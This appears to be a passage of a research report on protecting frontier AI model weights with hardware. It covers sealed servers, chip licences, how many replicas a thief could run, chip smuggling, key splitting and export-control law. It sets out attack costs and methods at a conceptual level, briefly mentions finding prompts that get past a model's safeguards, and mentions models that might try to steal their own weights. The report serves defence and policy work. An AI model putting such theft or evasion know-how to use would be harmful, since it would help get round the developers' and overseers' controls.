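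That estimate looks too high, because the attacker can request a new nonce after every guess and will sometimes get one that mostly selects bits the attacker already knows. The average chance of success per guess is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. If each new nonce and guess takes two seconds, the attack would take about six weeks. The designers could fix this with longer delays or more bits per licence.

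The design exists only on paper so far, and Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Someone who wants to run one stolen copy of the example model needs to unlock only about eight chips. A leading state could probably afford eight ion-beam machines, and if it made no mistakes, it could unlock all eight chips in the same 14 months that one chip takes.

### Licences for models

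An off-switch of this kind limits chips and computing time, but a licensed chip can run any model, including a stolen one. Petrie suggests a future extension in which licences allow a chip to run only particular weights. The chip could calculate a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them and compare it with the fingerprint in the licence.

The list would have to name the models a chip may run. A list of banned models would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint but has almost no effect on its answers. A list of permitted models is much stricter, but it would be awkward for researchers, whose weights change at every step of training. It is best suited to servers that run the same finished model for weeks.

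Even a strict list works only on chips that check it. Thieves who have the weights in readable form can run them on any accelerator that lacks the mechanism, including those already in use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping such accelerators in well-regulated data centers, but says malicious actors might still obtain some illegally.

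## How many copies could a thief run?

For the one-terabyte example model, hardware that keeps the weights sealed could mean that a thief runs 8 replicas instead of 1,000.

### Counting replicas and instances

Stored copies cost almost nothing. At 1 GB per second, duplicating the example model takes about 17 minutes and fills one more pocket-sized drive. Running a copy requires accelerators, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a smuggling case involving about 80,000 chips in servers worth $2.5 billion, which works out to roughly $250,000 per eight-chip server.

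The number of replicas *R* and the number of instances *I* are

*R* = Σ ⌊*M* / *m*⌋

*I* = *R* × *b*

*M* is the usable memory of one group of closely linked chips, such as a server, and *m* is the memory one replica needs. The brackets mean rounding down, and Σ means summing over all groups. Each replica serves *b* tasks at once.

A replica needs memory for its weights and for the working data of each task. Suppose the example model serves 100 tasks at once and each needs 5 GB. Then

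*m* = 1,000 + 100 × 5 = 1,500 GB

A server with eight 192 GB chips has 1,536 GB of memory, so it holds one 1,500 GB replica with 36 GB to spare. Across a thousand such servers, the spare memory adds up to the size of 24 replicas, but no single server has room for a second one. The formula therefore rounds down for each server separately.

### Readable weights or sealed servers

Suppose a thief has the readable weights and 8,000 chips, which make up 1,000 servers. The thief can run

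1,000 × 1 = 1,000 replicas, or 100,000 instances

The chips would cost about $250 million. If each used 1,200 watts, like a B200, they would draw 9.6 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data center's total power at roughly twice that of its chips, so the thief would need about 19 MW, enough for 15,000 American homes. A state could easily hide that much power use, but a criminal group would find it hard.

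Now suppose the thief has stolen eight servers instead. The servers still start and run the model, but the thief can't extract the weights from them. The thief can therefore run eight replicas, or 800 instances, and buying more chips doesn't increase that number. The servers would need only about 150 kilowatts, which a small industrial building could supply.

If the servers also need a licence and the last one runs out after 30 days, the thief gets

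8 × 30 = 240 replica-days

and then nothing. The thief with readable weights and 1,000 servers would do the same amount of work in under six hours.

### The effect of a single break

The seal might fail. Let *p* be the chance that the thief with eight sealed servers gets the readable weights out, and suppose this thief also has 8,000 ordinary chips waiting. The expected number of replicas is

*E* = (1 − *p*) × 8 + *p* × 1,000

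With *p* at 1 percent, this comes to 7.92 + 10, or about 18. The rare break contributes the 10, more than half the total. It would contribute less than a tenth only if *p* were below about 1 in 1,100, and nobody has tested an accelerator enclosure well enough to support a figure like that. The 1 percent is only an illustration.

The thief has a 99% chance of ending up with 8 replicas and a 1% chance of ending up with 1,000, so the average of about 18 matches neither outcome.

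A break matters so much because the seal protects one secret that all the copies share. Once the thief has the readable file, they can make more copies without another attack. These copies don't need a signing key or a licence, and they run on chips that the developer has never seen. The developer can't disable them by changing keys or revoking certificates.

Other kinds of break are less serious. An attacker who disables the licence check on one server, but still can't read the weights, can use that server permanently but has to repeat the work on the next one, so the effort grows with the number of copies. Designers should therefore try to ensure that an attacker who defeats one part of the protection gets only a working machine and not the weights.

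The thief also has eight chances to succeed, because each server holds the complete model. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

and the expected number of replicas would rise to about 85. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. A method that fails on one server will probably fail on an identical one, but the attacker also learns something from each server they ruin.

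Licences do little to limit use after a break, which is rare. Over a year, eight sealed servers without a licence would give 2,920 replica-days, and 1,000 unsealed replicas would give 365,000. With a 1 percent chance of a break on the first day, the expected total is about 6,500 replica-days without the 30-day licence and 3,900 with it. The licence removes over 90 percent of the use if no break happens, but only about 40 percent of the expected total. Nearly all of the remaining expected use comes from the 1 percent chance of a break.

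The result also depends on how many chips the thief has ready. With 80,000 chips instead of 8,000, a 1 percent chance of a break gives an expected 108 replicas, 100 of them from the break. A leading state is likely to have both more chips and a higher *p*. If *p* were 50 percent, which may be reasonable given the doubts about current enclosures described earlier, the expected number with 8,000 chips would be 504.

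### Is 100 tasks at once realistic?

Measurements from 2026 vary widely, and the assumed figure of 100 tasks falls within their range. The AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200, at about 30 tokens per second each. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test of the same model with 384 simultaneous agent sessions on B300 chips in an eight-way configuration.

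Shorter tasks need much less memory. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of benchmark results, lists 58,582 tokens per second for eight B200s running DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights. That would be enough for about 1,950 users at 30 tokens per second each.

| Hardware and work | Tasks at once per eight chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H200, coding agents | 11 | NVIDIA |
| The example server | 100 | Assumption |
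| B300, coding agents | 384 | SemiAnalysis |
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack, coding agents | 460 | NVIDIA |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 benchmark | About 1,950 | Calculated from NVIDIA's throughput |

The 41-fold gap between the H200 and the GB300 probably overstates how much better the newer chip is. Artificial Analysis, which runs AgentPerf, says that NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself. The H200 was also short of memory. Even at half a byte per weight, this model takes 800 GB of the 1,128 GB on eight H200s, which leaves little for working data.

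*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Li's index, a GB300 should serve 8 times as many agent requests as an H200, and NVIDIA's next generation should serve 2.2 times as many as the GB300. In a check with another model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput the index predicted.

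If the thief's servers handled 11 tasks each instead of 100, the two cases would give 11,000 and 88 instances. At 460 tasks each, they would give 460,000 and 3,680. The ratio between the two cases stays 125 to 1.

### Compression, sparse models and slow copies

The extreme compression described earlier only helps a thief get the weights out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* puts the limit for models that must run efficiently while compressed at about fourfold, from 16 bits per weight to 4, so the example model could shrink by only another factor of two.

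At half a byte per weight (500 GB), each server could hold two replicas, but that would be a poor use of the memory:

- With one replica, 1,036 GB is left for working data, enough for 207 tasks.
- With two replicas, 536 GB is left, enough for 107 tasks in total.

A thief who wants as much work as possible would choose the single replica. A cap that halves the number of replicas therefore wouldn't necessarily halve the work a thief can get done, and might not reduce it at all.

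Newer chips also have more memory. NVIDIA's table lists 180 GB for the B200, 270 GB for the B300 and 288 GB for the GB300. Eight B200s fall just short of the 1,500 GB the example requires, but the thief could serve 88 tasks instead of 100. Eight B300s could hold one replica and the working data for 232 tasks. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,736 GB, enough for 13 full replicas.

If the example were a mixture-of-experts model that used only 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token, each token would take a twentieth as much arithmetic. All the weights would still have to be in memory, because the next token might need any of them. The number of replicas would therefore stay the same, but each could serve more tasks until it ran out of memory for their working data. Memory traffic would fall by less than arithmetic, because 100 tasks use different groups of weights and together may use most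 of the model.

This design helps a thief with very little hardware more than one with thousands of chips. The weights could sit in the host memory of one large computer and pass to a single GPU as needed. At 50 GB per second, about the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured without encryption, sending all the weights takes 20 seconds per token. Sending only 50 billion of them takes one second. At one second per token, a thousand-token answer would take about 17 minutes, which is useless for a business but might be acceptable to someone with one important question. The replica formula would give this thief zero copies, so it counts only copies that run at a useful speed.

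Cheaper chips let a thief run proportionally more copies for the same money. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on GB300s in late 2025 bought 2.33 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*, AMD's MI355X produced tokens for 37 percent less than NVIDIA's B300. These savings help a thief with readable weights, who can buy any chip that will run the model, but not one with eight sealed servers.

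### Who has enough chips?

Estimates of computing power usually use H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed with that of an NVIDIA H100. Eight B200-class chips are roughly 20 H100-equivalents. Twenty real H100s have 1,600 GB of memory, so 20 H100-equivalents is a reasonable figure for one replica of the example model on either type of chip.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Replicas it could hold |
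|---|---|---|
| Average stock in a Chinese server listing, late 2024 | 1,200 | 60 |
| The Super Micro smuggling case | 141,000 | About 7,000 |
| All chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 33,000 (14,500–80,000) |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 87,000 |
| Chips that companies offer for rent | 9 million | 450,000 |

The last column assumes that the owner stops everything else and runs only the stolen model, so it is an upper limit.

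The first figure comes from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under US export controls. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and the table counts all the chips as H100s. Epoch AI based its smuggling estimate on indictments and press reports, adjusted for undetected cases. Its median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so a buyer there doesn't have to deal with criminal networks.

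These operations can be large. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The defendants allegedly set up fake equipment to satisfy auditors. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a similar case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center for inspectors to see, then shipped them to China. The chips can also reach a government directly. In an October 2026 case described in Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, the alleged buyers of more than $300 million worth of servers included the Chinese government.

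Chinese companies and the Chinese state could therefore run thousands of copies of a stolen model with chips they already have. They also hold legally imported and domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

There seem to be no public estimates of how much computing power criminal groups use themselves rather than sell. The budgets in RAND's scale give a rough idea of what such groups could afford. At $250,000 per server, a crime syndicate's $1 million budget would buy four servers, an ordinary state operation's $10 million would buy 40, and a top-priority operation's $1 billion would buy 4,000. Small smugglers may have even less. One case in Epoch AI's list involved a student with six A100s, which together have at most 480 GB of memory, too little to hold even the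 half-byte version of the example model.

A thief could rent chips instead of buying them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Running 1,000 replicas would take 20,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.2 percent of those available to rent. The cloud company might notice a new customer who wanted that many, but it would have trouble seeing which model the customer ran. If the thief rented GPUs in confidential mode, which developers use to hide their weights from the cloud company, the hardware would hide the stolen weights too.

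An AI developer in another country might be the most capable user of stolen weights, because it already has engineers who know how to serve large models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers it covers, at 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 31,000 replicas.

All these numbers are growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how many AI agents the world's chips can serve. A thief who kept a constant share of those chips and could run 100,000 instances at the start of that year could have run 460,000 by the end, using the same stolen file. But stolen weights lose value as other developers catch up, especially once someone publishes an equally good model.

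### Harms that need one copy and harms that need thousands

A thief needs only a stored copy of the weights to publish them. The thief's chips then no longer limit how many copies can run, because other people can run the model on theirs.

A thief who wants advice on making a biological or chemical weapon might need only one running copy. The slow parts of such a project are getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, and 1,000 more conversations would hardly speed them up. One copy is also enough to study how the model works or to find prompts that get past its safeguards, and those prompts might also work on the developer's own service.

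A thief would not need many copies for fraud or propaganda. One replica running 100 tasks at once, at 30 tokens per second each, writes about 259 million tokens a day, enough for half a million messages of 500 tokens each. A thief with eight replicas would probably run out of believable accounts to send from before running out of messages.

In hacking, the number of copies matters when the attack has to be fast. One copy could help a team break into a particular company over several weeks. Thousands of copies would help an attacker hit thousands of organizations before they fix a newly discovered flaw, since each target takes some work.

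A thief would need many copies to run a rival commercial service. OpenAI had about one billion users and 1.74 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and used roughly half of that computing power to serve its products. At the same ratio of users to computing power, 1,000 replicas could serve about 23 million users and eight could serve 184,000. AI research also benefits from having many chips, which the thief would have to divide between running the model and testing the model's ideas. A thief with 8,000 chips would still be far behind the developer, but a state with hundreds of thousands might not be.

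Sealing the weights thus protects strongly against harms that need thousands of copies, as long as the seal holds. It can also reduce some harms that need only one copy. A thief who can't read or change the weights can't publish them, and can't fine-tune away the model's safeguards if the hardware accepts only changes the developer has signed. The thief can still ask the model questions, and would have plenty of time to look for ways around the safeguards. Even with the 30-day licence, the eight stolen servers could do 24,000 task-days of work, about as much as one instance running continuously for 66 years.

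## Who is adopting these protections, and who would hold the keys?

The leading AI companies have promised to protect their weights better, but they have mostly set goals rather than committed to particular hardware. Meanwhile, they have begun to run closed models in buildings owned by customers and governments.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has come closest to asking for particular hardware. In a May 2024 blog post, it called for accelerators with their own cryptographic identities, so that developers could encrypt weights for specific GPUs. Anthropic announced in 2025 that two people must approve access to the weights of its most capable models.

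Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The 2025 version recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for less capable ones. Google presented these as levels the whole industry should reach, which is a weaker commitment than promising to reach them even if other companies don't. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from 2025, requires stricter security as a model's measured risk rises.

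Under these frameworks, each company judges for itself how dangerous its models are, and it can rewrite the framework. There is little outside evidence about the results. The assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are known only through a newspaper's sources, and there seem to be no comparable figures for Google or Microsoft.

### Closed models in customers' buildings

On 2 December 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centers (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer provides the space and electricity. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and runs everything else, including the accelerators, which are NVIDIA's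 or Amazon's own Trainium chips. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, is available this way in a limited number of regions.

Amazon says that the latest Nitro, its security hardware and firmware, gives "zero operator access". The main selling point is privacy, since neither Amazon nor Anthropic can read the customer's questions. But Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the new Nitro was also one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. For its US government cloud, AWS explicitly claims that no operator can access model weights while a model is running.

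These are vendor claims. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps in its protections against AWS staff, but the review came more than three years before the version that now runs Claude.

Protection against the cloud company's staff is also different from protection against the customer. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE told Pogorelec that confidential computing today protects the customer from the model, while OPAQUE's standard is meant to protect the model from the customer. A bank that keeps the servers on its own premises can have someone open one. Amazon would probably notice a server going offline, but the physical attacks of 2025 show that noticing may not be enough.

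Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, its supercomputer, which uses NVIDIA GPUs and is on a classified network. OpenAI worked with Microsoft on the deployment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. At a weapons laboratory like Los Alamos, armed guards and vetted staff provide much of the protection that an ordinary company would need from the hardware. The same year, Google began using NVIDIA's confidential computing to offer Gemini on customers' own air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks.

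Some customers avoid the problem by using published weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the arms maker Northrop Grumman runs open models on air-gapped servers. Microsoft offers another option, isolated cloud environments in which models run on private servers and send no data to the AI companies. This option is costly, and at least one customer was still deciding whether to use it.

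### The SL5 draft as a whole

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level achievable. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of its standard in March 2026, with input from about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-center firms. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but the acknowledgment doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

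The draft assumes the strongest attacker in RAND's ranking, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It covers networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers. Computers that can reach the weights stay in windowless rooms that are built to US rules for protecting intelligence secrets and contain no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

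The US rules require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked away. The TEE.fail attack reportedly takes three minutes, so the two-person rule might do more than the guards to prevent such an attack.

The draft requires five main features in an accelerator. Current chips have some of them:

| Feature | What it should stop | NVIDIA's Blackwell |
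|---|---|---|
| Root of trust with its own identity and key storage | Fake accelerators | Yes |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | A compromised server reading weights | Depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Wiretaps | Yes, for up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection for the cores and memory | Someone opening the chip | Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope |
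| Checks on which code runs, and in what order | Approved operations that together leak weights | Code checks depend on the CPU's TEE; order is unchecked |

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They are unsure whether suitable accelerators will exist in time, or whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A later version of the draft is meant to add defences designed specifically against models that try to steal their own weights.

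These protections could be needed before they are ready. The draft's main use case is a company automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own.

### Why chip makers have to agree early

A chip's circuits become final at tape-out, when the designers send the layout to the factory. New firmware can't add a missing circuit after that, so fast NVLink encryption had to wait for Blackwell.

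Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge AI companies to approach chip makers while the chip's architecture can still be changed. Suppose a new accelerator takes three years to go from architecture to mass production, and a developer needs a data center full of them by the end of 2029. The security features would have to be in the plans by 2026, before anyone knows exactly which models the chip will run.

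Google, Amazon and OpenAI design some of their own accelerators and can add these protections themselves. Other developers have to convince a supplier that enough customers will pay for them. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance, partly because some security measures cost more than a single company can justify. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could benefit from such spending. RAND asked independent reviewers to check the recommendations for bias.

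### Laws that track chips

Existing laws address the security of model weights but don't specify any hardware. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

The US Chip Security Act instead concerns the location of exported chips. The Senate bill, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. A House committee approved a rewritten bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had put the act in its annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

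The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or count advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package. The package had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

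Under an earlier version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026), regular inspections or statements from a trusted US company could satisfy the requirement. The amendment would not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. But it would make the department study ways to prevent tampering within two years, and allow it to require stronger mechanisms later. That might eventually create a market for the tamper-resistant accelerators that weight protection needs, although the rules would not cover chips inside the United States.

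One way to verify a chip's location is to time its answers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip can be at most

*d* = *v t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, round trip, is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's signing key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place.

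On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It gave no date for the requirement. NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had previously argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes the tool as an open-source program that reads data from GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

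For weight security, tracking mainly limits how many chips a thief can get. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights or running them on chips already in China.

### Chinese fears of a backdoor

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American calls for tracking features but published no evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It argued that hackers would find and use such features.

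It is hard to prove that a chip contains no hidden function, so a buyer who distrusts the supplier's government has little reason to accept a denial. This is a problem for weight protection too, because the secrecy that keeps a chip's owner from reading the weights could also hide a function that spies on the owner.

### One key for millions of chips

Different organisations hold the keys on which hardware protection depends:

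| Key | Usual holder | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key that certifies genuine chips | Chip maker | Certify a fake chip and ask key brokers for decryption keys |
| Key that signs firmware | Chip maker | Approve firmware that copies out the weights |
| The model's decryption key | Developer or cloud company | Decrypt a stolen copy of the file |
| Key that signs licences (proposed) | Chip maker or regulator | Unlock stolen chips |

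The first two keys affect every developer that uses the chips. The master key for HDCP, which encrypts video between players and screens, had a similarly broad reach. After someone published it in 2010, anyone could use it to generate keys that genuine devices would accept. The SL5 draft would keep developers dependent on the chip maker because it requires firmware signed by the manufacturer, as NVIDIA's GPUs already do.

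Several people can share control of a key so that none of them can use it alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting keys in this way for operations on the most sensitive models. The best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in the equation of a line or curve. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates

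*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

The three custodians receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. Any two of these points determine the line, which gives the key, *f*(0) = 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could give any key. Using a curve instead of a line makes it possible to require more than two custodians.

If each custodian has an independent 5 percent chance of losing their share to a thief, a key that needs three of five custodians has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen. The risks are not independent if all five use the same software or work for the same company. Combining the shares also recreates the key in one place. Threshold signatures avoid this because each custodian computes part of a signature, and the whole key never exists.

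Splitting a key between holders doesn't help if the flaw is elsewhere in the system. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them using keys split between two agencies. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get around this without obtaining either half of a key, by sending a false record of the key with their encrypted calls.

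Open designs can make hidden flaws easier to find. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA released Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust in data-center chips. Outsiders can check the design, although they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. The manufacturer could also let a developer require its own signature on new firmware, so that both companies had to approve it. A government would then have to pressure both to get malicious firmware installed.

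### Who could switch a model off?

Weight protection does not need a switch that disables the whole chip. If a key broker withholds a model's key, the server can't start that model but can still run others. This gives a hijacker less power than a general kill switch would, which answers much of NVIDIA's objection.

Akbank, a Turkish bank interested in running Claude on its own premises, told Amazon that it wanted "sovereign infrastructure" because Turkish rules require banks to keep their systems and data in the country. Having the servers in Turkey satisfies such a rule, but if they need keys or licences from an American company, that company could stop the model, either by choice or because the US government ordered it to. Longer licences would give the bank more time to find a replacement, but they would also give someone who stole the servers more time to use the model.

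### Power over capable models

If a model runs only where its developer allows, a few executives could control a technology that many others depend on. Closed weights already give developers much of this power. Strong hardware protections would make that power more reliable, since neither a court nor a rival could obtain the weights without the developer's help.

Theft wouldn't spread the power evenly, though, because few thieves other than large states and companies have enough chips to use a model at scale. Shared key control is a better way to limit developers. For example, a company could need an outside custodian's approval before loading a dangerous model onto more than a certain number of servers. Shared control works only if the custodians are independent, because five employees who report to the same chief executive provide little protection against that executive.

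Outside custodians could misuse their position too. If a government held one of the required shares, it could block a model for political reasons. Requiring three shares out of five, with no organisation holding more than one, would prevent any single custodian from using the key alone or blocking its use.

### Inspecting a sealed model

Academics, regulators and safety testers may need to examine models that they can't be trusted to keep secret. Attestation allows an evaluation roughly like this:

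1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a test program and calculate its fingerprint.
2. A protected server loads the program and the encrypted weights.
3. The server runs the tests and signs a report with the results and the fingerprints of the program and the weights.
4. The evaluator checks the signature, and later checks that the servers answering the public's questions report the same fingerprint for the weights.

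The last step shows that the model the developer released is the one that passed the tests. But the evaluator can run only tests that both sides approved in advance. Interpretability research is harder, because the intermediate values it relies on can reveal the weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive programming inside the protected area, so even the developer's own researchers would have to get each new piece of code approved and signed.

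Privacy can also prevent a developer from noticing misuse. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic changed its policy in June 2026 so that it could keep customers' data to check for misuse of Fable. A large US utility cancelled a planned trial when Anthropic refused to commit permanently to keeping no data. On-premises systems that hide all conversations from the developer would satisfy such customers, but someone else would have to watch for misuse.

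### Does it matter once others publish?

A thief has little reason to steal a model when an equally good one is free to download. Open models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones.

Protection is still useful when open models are close behind. If they are six months behind, a defence that holds for six months protects a model for most of the time when it is uniquely valuable, and the developer can then move the protection to its next model. But protection stops preventing some harms once open models become capable enough to cause them. For example, guarding a model that can give dangerous biological advice no longer prevents that harm once anyone can download an equally capable one. The case for hardware protection is therefore strongest for models well ahead of anything published, especially those that companies use internally for AI research.

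### Lessons from discs and game consoles

Film studios and console makers have relied for decades on devices built to hide secret keys from their owners. DVDs carried encrypted films, and every licensed player had a key. In 1999 hackers extracted a poorly protected key from a software player, and soon released a program that could copy almost any DVD. The studios couldn't change the discs they had already sold. Blu-ray's designers added a way to block compromised players, but it worked only on discs made after a player was blocked. Similarly, a key broker that revokes a server can refuse it new keys but can't take back those it has already released.

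Console makers had more control because they designed the whole machine. Even so, in 2002 Andrew Huang, then a student at MIT, read a secret key from Microsoft's first Xbox by tapping the link between two of its chips. Every Xbox contained the same key. The interposer attacks of 2025 exploit the same kind of exposed connection.

Sony made a different mistake with the PlayStation 3. It used the type of signature described earlier, which needs a new secret number *k* each time, but used the same *k* repeatedly. With two signatures *s*₁ and *s*₂ on messages with fingerprints *z*₁ and *z*₂, anyone can calculate

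*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) (mod *n*)

and then the signing key. Hackers announced this in 2010 and could then sign their own software so that the console accepted it as Sony's.

Microsoft did much better with the Xbox One. For about a decade after its launch in 2013, nobody publicly managed to play pirated games on it. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, said in a 2019 talk that the team wanted an attack to cost more than ten games at $60 each, or $600 per console. The Xbox One's record suggests that careful design can hold off an owner with plenty of time. But a console is secure enough when hacking it costs more than buying the games, whereas a spy agency might spend millions of dollars to open one server that held a leading model.

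A developer that runs its model in data centers also has advantages that console makers lacked. It can give every server a different key, keep the servers under guard and watch for missing ones. These advantages shrink when a customer keeps the servers in its own building, and disappear when the model runs in cars and phones.
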